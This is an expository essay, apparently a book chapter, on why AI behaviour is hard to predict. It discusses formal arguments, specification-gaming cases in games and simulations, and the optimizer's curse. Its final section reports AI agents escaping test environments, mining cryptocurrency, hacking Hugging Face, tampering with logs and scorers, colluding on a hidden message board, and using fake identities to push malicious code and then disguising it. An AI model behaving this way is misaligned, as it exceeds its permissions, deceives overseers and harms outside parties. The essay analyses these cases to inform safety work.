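In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) turns Vinge's principle into a formal claim about superintelligence. He defines unpredictability as people's inability to "precisely and consistently predict what specific actions" an intelligent system will take, even if they know its final goals. He argues by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, they could make the same decisions, which would make them as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

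If "accurately" means getting every decision right, the proof repeats the Deep Blue argument and has the same limit. Someone can correctly predict that a superintelligence will answer "four" when asked for two plus two without being as smart as it is. The proof establishes that people will get some decisions wrong, but not which ones or how many. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can still do better than chance, though he expects it to do worst with very capable systems in unfamiliar domains.

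The proof also doesn't rule out predicting a program's move by running a copy. Someone who has the program, the same inputs and the same random numbers can find out its move before the original makes it. Arbital's version of the principle allows for this with the words "without machine aid". A reader there asks whether a person could do Deep Blue's calculations on paper, but that would take too long to be useful. AlphaGo could play out roughly 40,000 fast games a second on an empty board, so a person working through one such game an hour without stopping would need more than four and a half years to reproduce one second of them. A second computer would be fast enough, but the copy would still need the same inputs. In Go, the program needs only the position on the board, while an agent on the internet responds to whatever websites and people do. If a copy of Andrew's agent had been tested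 on a mock-up of the booking system that, unlike the real one, checked who was cancelling, it would have found no flaw to exploit.

The proof also doesn't rule out checking a move after a system has proposed it. Checking is often much easier than finding. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 works. Andrew had not thought of cancelling a stranger's booking, but he would have understood the proposal at once if the agent had shown it to him first. A reviewer who only wants to know whether a plan harms somebody may not need to know whether it will work. Checking fails when the harm depends on facts the reviewer lacks, as with the air conditioner, or when there is no time to check.

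Yampolskiy's proof doesn't support his conclusion that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible. A system that can only switch a lamp on or off may be impossible to predict and still be harmless, because both actions are harmless. People can sometimes prove that every action open to a system has some property without knowing which action it will take. Yampolskiy himself says in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that people can verify an unchanging tic-tac-toe program from its source code and that such a program is fully controllable. The proof doesn't address the hard question of whether anyone can do the same for a powerful system in a rich domain.

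As a rule of thumb, he also suggests that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the system. The examples so far count against this. A perfect tic-tac-toe machine surprises nobody, however intelligent it is, and Andrew's agent surprised him even though it wasn't exceptionally intelligent.

Some predictions hold even for a superintelligence. Yampolskiy quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who expects economic rationality to make competing superintelligent agents partly predictable, and thinks that knowing their makers' values would reveal much about where they would steer the world. Yampolskiy also quotes Michael Nielsen, who proposes using the laws of physics to rule out some outcomes. For example, no agent, however intelligent, can turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. For safety, ruling out an outcome has an advantage over forecasting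 one, because it covers every strategy, including those nobody has thought of. But it is only as reliable as the knowledge behind it, and there are far fewer well-established limits on persuasion or markets than on chemistry.

### Rice's theorem and computational irreducibility

Rice's theorem, a 1953 result from computer science, often appears in arguments about unpredictable AI, including Yampolskiy's. It states that no method can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

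No checker can tell, for every program, whether it would ever cancel a stranger's booking. If one could, we could use it to find out whether any program P eventually finishes. We would write a new program that runs P with its outputs disconnected and then cancels a stranger's booking. The new program would cancel the booking only if P finished, so checking it would tell us whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine this for every program.

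Rice's theorem applies to payroll software as much as to a superintelligence, and people still verify important properties of particular programs. They can write a program in a form that makes the proof easy, or use a checker that is sometimes inconclusive. A program that must stop after a fixed number of steps and has a finite list of possible inputs falls outside the theorem, because someone could in principle run it on every input. The number of cases can still make this impractical, regardless of Rice's theorem. Just 100 yes-or-no inputs give about 10³⁰ cases.

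Some programs are what Stephen Wolfram calls computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to learn what they will have done after a million steps is to carry out all million steps. A forecaster can still run a copy of such a program, but this takes as much computation as the original, so the forecast arrives early only if the copy starts sooner or runs on a faster machine.

Irreducible systems can also have predictable large-scale behaviour. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to fixed rules. They built coarser automata that reproduced the large-scale behaviour of irreducible ones while ignoring the small details. Vingean uncertainty similarly combines a predictable outcome with unpredictable steps. A coarse forecast is useful to someone who cares only about the overall pattern, but much less useful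 where one small, irreversible step can cause a disaster.

### Unpredictable because inconsistent

A system may also be hard to predict because it is unreliable, not because it has superior insight. For example, a language model may answer the same question differently each time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of language models' error comes from such inconsistency. The paper is named after an earlier theory that more intelligent agents behave less coherently.

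The team gave each model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, and it runs from 0 (the model always fails the same way) to 1 (its errors are entirely inconsistent).

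In the programming tasks, each automatic test is scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If a model passes a test with frequency p, its error is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). Three invented examples of models illustrate how the measure behaves.

| Record on the tests | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same half | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
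| Fails every test half the time | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Fails every test 1% of the time | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

For multiple-choice questions, the main measure compares probability distributions instead, but the division works the same way. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, which comes in several sizes. They answered questions about science (the GPQA benchmark), general knowledge (MMLU) and their own attitudes to things like being switched off. They also fixed bugs in real software (SWE-bench).

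The clearest result is that error-incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning or the number of actions on all these tasks. Harder questions take more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared longer-than-median and shorter-than-median attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence and about the same accuracy. The LessWrong post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation. A short chain of plausible reasoning may be able to support fewer of the possible answers than a long one can, in which case the correlation would come from the questions rather than the models. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but under either one the correlation is a reason for caution for anyone who has to rely on a long run.

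The results on model size are mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more accurate throughout, and their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though the team calls this trend noisy. The team also trained small models, of 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell faster than variance as these models grew. The team interprets this to mean that the models learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

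RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the small models missed the target because they lacked ability, which is little evidence of whether a capable system would pursue the wrong goal. He also points out that variance can make up a high share of a model's error even when the model makes hardly any error. The third model in the table has by far the highest error-incoherence and is also by far the most reliable. In a reply, the study's side conceded that the word "coherence" had confused readers and that some of the implications for AI safety were overstated. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, which fits the data better than the original emphasis did.

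Hägele and colleagues still expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In their illustration, an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. The harm would be the same whether bias or variance caused it, but the operator should care which it was because the remedies differ. When the team averaged groups of o4-mini's answers to the science questions, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias stayed the same. For the second model in the table, averaging 32 attempts would cut the variance from 0.25 to about 0.008 and leave the squared bias at 0.25. Averaging also requires attempts without lasting effects, and the team notes that it is impractical for actions in the world, where people usually can't restore the starting conditions.

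The study measures inconsistency only in failures. Sohl-Dickstein, its senior author, has since stressed that this is separate from how much successful attempts resemble each other. If a model repairs the same program in 30 different ways and passes every test each time, there are no errors to measure, even though nobody could have predicted which repair it would make. The measure therefore can't detect this kind of unpredictability, known as Vingean uncertainty.

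The tasks also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that the tasks' objectives contained no meaningful mistakes. They worry that where people have specified an objective badly, the gap between the stated and intended objectives will become the main source of error as models become more capable and other errors shrink. There was such a gap between what Andrew told his agent to do and what he wanted. Measured against what he wanted, the cancellation could have been bias or variance, depending on whether the agent would do the same thing again, and no one has reported running it a second time.

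## How an effective new strategy causes harm

An unexpected strategy is a problem only when its results are unacceptable. AlphaGo's Move 37 surprised nearly everyone who saw it and harmed nobody. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a system can do great harm without being conscious or hostile. But they insist that every step from an initial failure to a catastrophe needs its own evidence, because the effects have to reach the real world, spread, and defeat people's attempts to stop them.

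A new strategy can cause harm in at least four ways. It may exploit a gap in the objective or in the simulator. It may work well on average but leave little margin for error. The system may have chosen it because of an error in its estimates. Other systems and people may also respond to it in ways nobody tested. The best-documented examples come from games and simulations, where researchers can replay what happened and the only loss is a score. These examples are better evidence of how the mechanisms work than of how often they would do damage elsewhere.

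### Gaps in the objective or the simulator

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, occurs when a system satisfies its stated objective in a way that the people who wrote the objective did not intend. One example comes from NetHack, a dungeon-exploration game. The agent's task was to find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down, past many monsters. The training software gave a reward of 50 for reaching the Oracle and nothing before that. An untrained agent almost never gets there, so it has no success to learn from.

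Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, therefore added a second reward. They showed Llama 2, a language model from Meta, pairs of messages that the game displays to players, and asked which message was the better sign. It preferred a message about a staircase, for example, to "It's solid stone." The team trained a small network to turn these preferences into a number, and then trained the agent on

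total reward = 0.1 × language model's reward + 10 × game's reward.

The agent completed the task in about 30% of runs, although no earlier method had made real progress without human demonstrations. (Dharna and colleagues give the figure as 40%, but the original paper reports about 30%.) The team found that the agent almost never left the first level. It survived there for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mould, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed the mould, ate the corpse and began to hallucinate, which makes monsters look like other characters. It then found another monster and waited near it, without fighting back when attacked, until the monster happened to look like the Oracle. The software checked only whether a nearby character looked like the Oracle, so it recorded a success.

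An agent trained on the game's reward alone never found this trick. Klissarov and colleagues call the phenomenon misalignment by composition, meaning that two rewards can each produce acceptable behaviour separately but unwanted behaviour together. However, the game's reward may have been flawed on its own. The agent trained only on that reward made no useful progress on the task by any route, so its failure to cheat is weak evidence that the reward was sound. The faulty check already existed, and training on the language model's reward apparently gave the agent the survival skills to reach it. If a weaker system doesn't misbehave, that is therefore little evidence that a stronger one won't.

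The team also reworded the instructions to Llama 2 while keeping nearly the same meaning. With the new wording, the agent went down through the dungeon and found the real Oracle. Nobody could have told from the two sets of instructions which one would lead to the hallucinations. Once the researchers knew about the loophole, they could easily close it. In another experiment, they changed the software so that it no longer counted a success while the agent was hallucinating, and the agent still solved the task, though less often.

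Some gaps don't involve a faulty check. A NetHack player starts with a pet, and killing it earns points and stops it from killing monsters that the player could have killed for more points. The agent that Klissarov and colleagues trained on the game's score killed its pet in 99.4% of games. The agent trained only on the language model's reward did so in about 33%, with wide variation between training runs, and still got a better score. Most human players would spare the pet without anyone telling them to, just as most people would leave a stranger's gym booking alone.

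In other cases the objective is correct but the simulator is inaccurate. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulator with movable boxes, ramps and walls. At each step, the hiders earned +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers earned the opposite. Agents could also grab objects and lock them in place, but earned no direct reward for doing so.

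After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and after another 10 million, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there. The researchers thought this would be the last stage. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers started bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box and riding it to the shelter. The simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, so an agent on top of a box could move it by gripping it.

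By these rough counts, about 270 million of the 380 million games passed between the locking of the ramps and the first box-surfing. Someone who inspected the system at 300 million games would have seen a stable contest that the researchers believed they understood. Further training without new behavior is therefore only limited reassurance, at least while the system is still learning.

Box-surfing was one of several exploits. Dharna and colleagues report that an early version of the game had no boundaries, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. After the researchers closed off the area, hiders learned to push ramps out through its corners at the correct angle. The researchers could repair each flaw only after the agents had exploited it.

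A strategy that exploits the objective can keep producing the wrong result after deployment while its score stays high. One that exploits the simulator will probably stop working, since a real robot can't drag along the box it is standing on. This failure does no harm if there is time to try something else, but it may do a lot of harm if people have relied on the strategy and given up their alternatives.

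Training in the real world removes the simulator's errors, but the objective can still be flawed. In an experiment by Bird and Layzell that Dharna and colleagues describe, an evolutionary program rearranged physical circuits to produce a steady signal at 25,000 cycles per second. One circuit got a near-perfect score by acting as a radio and amplifying signals from computers in the laboratory. The score was based on only two milliseconds of output, during which the amplified signal seemed stable.

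All of these are research systems with fairly crude checks, and a company controlling a power station would presumably test more carefully. The cases don't show how many such gaps remain in carefully engineered software. But the NetHack software had been available since 2020, and earlier algorithms had not exposed its mistake, so ordinary use doesn't find every gap.

### Thin safety margins

Diplodocus did well under the rules of its game and on the score it was trained on, but some of its strategies made experts uncomfortable. Meta built it to play a version of Diplomacy in which players can't talk to each other. Seven players each control a European power in the years before the First World War. They write their orders separately and reveal them at the same time. They fight over 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 wins.

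Markus Zijlstra, the expert who worked on Cicero, told Dharna and colleagues that Diplodocus tended to play Germany as a naval power, although people usually favor armies. Fleets are of little use for defending Germany, so the opening relied almost entirely on an attack on Scandinavia. It would fail if France attacked Germany's weak western border. Most French players could have done so but didn't, because they didn't see a Germany full of fleets as a threat to them. In a separate game, Diplodocus played England and abandoned its whole homeland, so it could no longer build new units. It later fought its way back and ended in a very strong position.

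Dharna and colleagues attribute this to the difference between average and worst-case results. Reinforcement learning favours strategies with the highest average reward, while human experts often give extra weight to the worst possible outcome. For example, a cautious plan might always score 20%, while a bold one scores 60% in 45% of games and zero in the rest. The bold plan averages 27%, so training on average score will favour it. That is sensible over 50 games, but someone who plays only once has a 55% chance of scoring zero.

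Zijlstra suspects that he could raise his average by copying the German opening, but he won't play all of it because he hates the idea of throwing away a game in which he would otherwise do very well. Libratus's overbets in poker looked similarly reckless to professionals and also paid off on average.

The scoring rule may have encouraged Diplodocus to take risks. If nobody wins outright, a player with C supply centres scores

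C² / (sum of the squares of all players' centres).

A player with 6 centres scores 36/232, or about 16%, when four others have 7 each. Suppose the player can gamble on an equal chance of having 12 centres or none, with the other four sharing the rest as evenly as possible. Twelve centres would score about 54%, so the gamble averages 27%. It leaves the expected number of centres at 6 but raises the expected score by nearly three quarters. A system that maximises this score should often accept such gambles, whether it found them by reinforcement learning or in some other way.

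Diplodocus took these risks even though its designers had tried to keep it close to human play. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, first trained a network to imitate people, then gave each action a total of

expected score + λ × log(probability that the imitating network gives the action).

A large λ keeps the program close to human habits. After the first turn, Diplodocus chose its own actions with λ = 0.0001. At that setting, an action that people choose 10,000 times less often than another needs an advantage of only 0.0001 × ln 10,000 = 0.0009, or 0.09 percentage points of score, to become equally likely. At λ = 0.1, the highest value it used to model other players, the same action would need an advantage of 92 percentage points. Diplodocus therefore predicted fairly human play from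 others but could depart from it for a tiny gain, as long as the unusual action was among the 30 or so it considered.

Diplodocus had good results, but they don't prove that its style was better than the best human players' style. Bakhtin and colleagues ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, and each game had one program and six people. Two versions of Diplodocus played 50 games each and had average scores of 27% and 26%, both with a standard error of 4 percentage points. An equal share among seven players would be 14.3%. One person averaged 25% over 13 games, with a standard error of 6 percentage points, and the researchers say the margins are too wide to settle who was stronger. The contractor running the tournament also ended many of the first 80 or so games earlier than planned.

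Three experts then reviewed games from the tournament without knowing which program had played in which. They disagreed sharply about Diplodocus-Low, the version trained with less pressure to play like a human. One called it exceptional, though too ready to gamble for tournament play. Another found it very strong and noticed moves that were unlike a person's but better. The third called it very weak, because it often abandoned its own position for adventures that mostly failed. In one example, it was playing England and had moved into Portugal while Germany held Edinburgh. Zijlstra's story of the English comeback is therefore a poor guide to how such gambles usually end.

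Maximising the average score makes sense over many games when a loss affects only one of them. It is much less suitable when one failure ends everything. A strategy with a 1% chance of ruin per use has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 uses (0.99¹⁰⁰). Designers can account for this by making the penalty for ruin large enough. For example, a gamble that gains 1 with 99% probability is worth taking on average unless the loss in the remaining 1% is greater than 99. In Diplomacy, though, the lowest possible score is 0, so a sudden collapse scores no worse than a slow defeat. If the objective for a high-stakes system has a similar floor, training does not encourage the system to keep reserves against disaster.

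### Choosing a plan because of an error

A system that compares many plans can choose badly even if its objective is right and its estimates are unbiased. Suppose it compares 100 plans, each with a true value of 0. People have used 10 of them often enough for the estimates of their value to have a typical error (standard deviation) of 0.2. Nobody has tried the other 90, so their estimates have a typical error of 1. All the errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0.

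On average, the highest such error grows with the number of plans, from about 1.54 times the typical error for 10 plans to 2.47 times for 90.

| Plans | Number | Typical error | Highest estimate, on average | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 10 | 0.2 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Untried | 90 | 1 | 2.47 | 0 |

An untried plan almost always has the highest estimated value, about 2.5, and the chance that a familiar plan ranks first is less than one in a billion. This happens without any preference for novelty. The system's estimates have the largest errors for the plans it knows least about, so picking the highest estimate tends to pick a plan whose value is greatly overestimated. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

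In this example the choice only leads to disappointment, because every plan is worth the same. If the untried plans are truly worth −1, the system will still choose one of them more than 99.9% of the time. They would have to be about 2.1 worse than the familiar plans before a familiar plan had an even chance of being chosen. The system would then often choose a plan much worse than what people already do, while reporting that it is much better.

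More search makes the problem worse, though slowly. The best-looking of 1,000 untried plans appears to be worth about 3.2, and the best-looking of a million about 4.9. A larger search may also find better plans, but in this example there are none, so all the apparent improvement is error.

That assumption is deliberately unfavourable to search. If the true values of the untried plans also vary, with a standard deviation of 1, the winner looks worth about 3.5 but is really worth about 1.7. The system has then found a valuable plan but overestimates its value by a factor of about two. This may be fine for an advertising campaign, but it is more dangerous if someone uses the estimate to justify removing a backup.

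The errors may also be correlated. If one model produces all the estimates, its mistakes will affect many plans in the same way. If the errors of the untried plans have a correlation of 0.75, the highest estimate is only half as far above those plans' average as it would be with independent errors. But a shared mistake can also make all the untried plans look better than the familiar ones, and comparing the untried plans with each other won't reveal it.

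One remedy is to trust the less certain estimates less. If planners expect the true values of plans to differ from 0 by about 0.2, they can multiply each estimate by

0.2² / (0.2² + typical error²).

This halves the best familiar estimate, from 0.31 to 0.15, and cuts the best untried one from 2.47 to 0.10, so the familiar plan ranks first. But the correction depends on knowing how large the errors are. Planners who wrongly thought the untried estimates were as accurate as the familiar ones would reduce 2.47 only to 1.24 and still choose the untried plan. Planners can also test the top-ranked plan again with fresh evidence, which has no tendency to repeat the first error, but they may not be able to get that evidence for a plan that nobody can safely try.

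People risk the same problem when they make decisions from data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) surveyed *Management Science* papers from 2015 to 2024 and found 53 that were susceptible. These papers used data to build a model, chose the policy that did best in the model, and then relied on a model to judge how well the policy would do. The count shows that the practice is common in one leading journal, but not how wrong any of the 53 papers were.

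An AI system can go further and steer towards situations where its model is wrong. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate the video game Doom, then trained an agent entirely inside the imitation. The agent learned to move in a way that kept the monsters from ever firing, and in some runs it made fireballs vanish as they formed. Ha and Schmidhuber warned that such a strategy will fail in the actual game, usually because it leads to situations unlike those in the training data.

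The agent could also read the imitation's internal state, which a player of the real game can't do, so it had more ways to exploit mistakes than most planning systems would have. Still, its training rewarded any sequence of actions that led to a good result in the imitation, even a result that could never happen in Doom. Random testing might have missed the error, because random movements would seldom produce the sequence that triggered it.

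### Responses from other systems and people

A strategy that is safe in isolation can become harmful once others adapt to it. Suppose two shops sell the same product and let software set their prices every day. Each makes £50 a day if both charge a high price, and £20 if both charge a low price. A shop that undercuts a high-priced rival makes £80 that day, but the rival charges the low price from the next day on.

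Undercutting then brings in an extra £30 once and costs £30 on every later day. If δ is how much a program values £1 of tomorrow's profit compared with £1 today, undercutting pays only if

80 + 20δ/(1 − δ) > 50/(1 − δ),

which means δ < 0.5. A program that puts more weight on the future does better by keeping its price high, and so does its rival. The customers pay more, although neither owner asked for this and the programs never exchanged a message. Economists call it tacit collusion.

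Fast software makes such an arrangement easier to sustain. If the rival took 30 days to respond, undercutting would be profitable for any δ below 0.977, instead of only below 0.5. Testing one program against a rival with a fixed high price would be misleading, because undercutting is always profitable against a rival that never responds. The tester would see the program cut prices and might conclude that it was good for customers.

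This arithmetic shows that high prices can last once both programs have learned to respond to a price cut, but not that the programs will learn to do so. The shops are in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which the LOLA programs learned to cooperate but simpler ones usually did not. The outcome may therefore depend on details of the learning method that neither a shop owner nor a regulator would normally know. Real markets also have more sellers, changing costs and customers who can go elsewhere, all of which make high prices harder to maintain.

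Researchers have seen apparent collusion between programs in training. Dharna and colleagues describe PAIRED, a method from 2020 in which one program designs tasks and two others, the protagonist and the antagonist, attempt them. The designer and the antagonist both earn

antagonist's score − protagonist's score,

and the protagonist tries to make this difference smaller. The idea is that the designer will create tasks that are difficult but possible, since the antagonist has to succeed at them. When the researchers tried this on a robot-control task, the designer could change the resistance of the joints during an attempt. It appeared to tell the two players apart, making the task easier for the antagonist and much harder for the protagonist. The protagonist then learned little.

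The researchers never fully established how the designer recognised its partner. It may have used the positions that each player tended to reach, and the antagonist may have learned to return to positions that identified it. The two programs shared a reward, so their cooperation is less surprising than cooperation between rival shops would be. But the researchers had intended the designer to test the players fairly, and the scores alone would have looked like the large gap the method was meant to create.

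Good results against copies of itself can also hide how badly a system will do against other players. DORA, an earlier Diplomacy program, learned entirely by self-play and did very well against itself. In Bakhtin and colleagues' tournament with human players, its average score was 13%, slightly less than an equal share, and it ranked 32nd of 43. One expert noted that when DORA played Turkey, it repeatedly acted as if Russia would not attack. More self-play would not necessarily have helped, because a group of programs can settle on conventions that people don't share. Bakhtin and colleagues also report that two equally well-trained programs can each appear very weak when playing among copies of the other.

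People also adapt, sometimes after a single encounter. Cicero's excuse for not replying worked poorly on players who heard it more than once. The German naval opening worked because most French players thought it was harmless. Hypothetically, if it scores 45% when France holds back and 5% when France attacks, its average score depends on how often France attacks. It would beat a safer opening that scores 25% only if fewer than half of French players attack. Opponents can learn from each success, so past wins may overstate how well the strategy will do next time.

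In high-stakes settings, machines may also respond to each other too quickly for people to interrupt them. Suppose that a trading program reacts to every 1% fall in a share's price by selling enough to push it down another 0.6%. In a test where the program trades alone, an initial fall of 1% grows to a total of 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5% and then the selling dies out, so the program passes. When two unchanged copies trade in the same market, they together turn each 1% fall into a further 1.2%, so every round of selling is larger than the last, and the tenth adds more than 6%.

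In real markets, buyers step in when prices fall and exchanges can halt trading, so the selling wouldn't continue for long in this simple way. The example still applies more widely, because many organisations may use the same or similar models. Sienicki and Sienicki name shared models and infrastructure as one reason why failures could happen together, while stressing that this alone doesn't make a catastrophe likely. A halt works in a stock market because trading can wait an hour while people find out what is going on, but it is much less useful for an electricity grid, where stopping the system may itself be the disaster.

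## Unforeseen behaviour of AI agents in tests and in use

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, failed a test in τ2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, by finding a way to help the customer. The model played an airline's service agent. A distressed customer wanted to move his flights by two days, but the airline did not allow flight changes on basic economy tickets like his. The benchmark's designers expected the model to refuse. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, the model noticed that the policy let every passenger change cabin, and let passengers outside basic economy change their flights. It proposed upgrading the ticket first and then moving the flights, which would cost the customer more but give him what he wanted.

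Anthropic calls this route legitimate, and each step complied with the written policy. An airline that sells cheap, inflexible tickets to charge more for flexible ones would probably not object, since the customer still pays for flexibility. An airline that restricts changes for another reason might call it a loophole. Anthropic adds that clever ways around intended constraints could count as reward hacking in other contexts, so the company knew this kind of behaviour well. The benchmark's designers could have found the route by reading two clauses of their policy together. Because they counted an ending they hadn't expected as a failure, the score could not distinguish useful unexpected behaviour from harmful unexpected behaviour.

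### ROME and the cryptocurrency mining

Researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba built ROME, a language-model agent for programming and other computer work. They trained it partly by reinforcement learning, during which it ran code and used tools on Alibaba's cloud servers. They expected it to work on the task in its prompt and stay inside a closed test environment. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduces ROME, reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining.

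The team first suspected an intruder or a badly configured network. But the violations recurred at irregular times over several runs, so the team compared the firewall's timestamps with the training logs. The violations coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. ROME had left its intended environment and diverted graphics processors from training to mining. Neither action was prompted or needed for the tasks. The paper lists the consequences as lost computing power, higher running costs, and legal and reputational exposure, but does not quantify them.

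The paper describes the mining as a side effect of reinforcement learning. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* goes further and presents it as a way to reach a high score, but also says that the trigger is unclear and that ROME's training data may have included material about mining. Nobody has shown that mining earned ROME any reward. If it earned none, the mining doesn't meet the definition of an unanticipated strategy, which requires a connection with the objective. It would be closer to a behaviour that training had failed to remove.

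*Let It Flow* calls this class of behaviour unanticipated, but it also describes filtering the training data in four stages, partly to stop an agent from learning to exploit weak test scripts instead of solving the task. The team had therefore foreseen cheating on the score, but not misuse of the servers. Other people had foreseen such misuse, at least in the abstract. A Bloomberg column carried by Mint cites the paperclip maximiser, one of the field's oldest thought experiments, in which a machine told to make paperclips treats people as obstacles to getting more resources. After the incident, the ROME team built practice tasks with hidden hazards, such as a code-editing job in which changing a protected system file looks convenient, and prepared safe solutions for the agent to learn from.

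### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can attack software. Each task asks an agent to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models ran with fewer safeguards than the company's public products because the purpose was to learn what they could do. OpenAI expected the agents to work on their tasks separately, without internet access. Instead, agents left their intended environments, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

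Most of the activity came from agents running a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. They shared discoveries and divided up work on an unauthorised message board. Three outside investigators, from the AI evaluation organisation METR and the safety group Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what happened. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe a coordinated attack lasting several days. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they found about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages, with 700 agents taking part in the attack.

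Many agents continued to attack Hugging Face for days after they had the correct flag, although this did not raise their score. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a short summary of the findings, that the agents developed a cheat for all of ExploitGym within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it, and even tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI explains that some agents had read the published paper and code for ExploitGym, which describe a scorer that also checks whether an agent used the intended flaw. OpenAI's own version did not check this.

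A forecaster who knew OpenAI's real scoring rule and assumed the agents were competent would have expected them to stop once they had the flag. Knowing a system's objective is therefore not enough to predict what it will do, because the system may be working from a mistaken version of it.

The agents also influenced each other. In one case, an agent noted in its recorded reasoning that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, and it paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Testing one agent alone would not have shown how it responded to such a message.

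By the time OpenAI intervened, the agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Some agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, had copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Agents had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, though the company says its customers' data was unaffected. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company connected it with Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI's position was close to that of Wiener's operator, who has a working off switch but doesn't know it is time to use it.

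OpenAI had many signs of what might happen. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) notes that people have known about reward hacking for at least a decade, and gives the example of a program that learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing a boat race. In late May, one OpenAI team saw both the message board and forbidden internet access, but the people who handled a related security incident in July did not know how significant these were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the report as showing that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The report also states that the guardrails on OpenAI's public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe.

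The independent investigators can't confirm all of this. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, so the account of May and June is mainly the company's own. OpenAI also has an interest in how people divide the blame between its models, its training and its security staff.

### AISI's 122 runs

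The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar surprise in the same month while comparing two cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks). An agent had to solve a challenge on the network, such as finding protected data. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the model developers' filters against misuse. It did not expect agents to use the internet against real people.

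AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent running Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It used several invented identities to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no real-world harm from the actions, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. AISI had given the agents the access they used, so they did not escape from its test environment.

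AISI published the number of runs for the two models involved, so it is possible to work out rates.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

The runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI says the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity. If the runs had been independent, the true rate for Mythos 5 under these conditions would probably lie between about 11% and 35%, and even zero in 44 runs would be compatible with a true rate of several per cent. Because they were not, the uncertainty is wider. The rates also provide little evidence about ordinary use, where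 the developers' filters are on.

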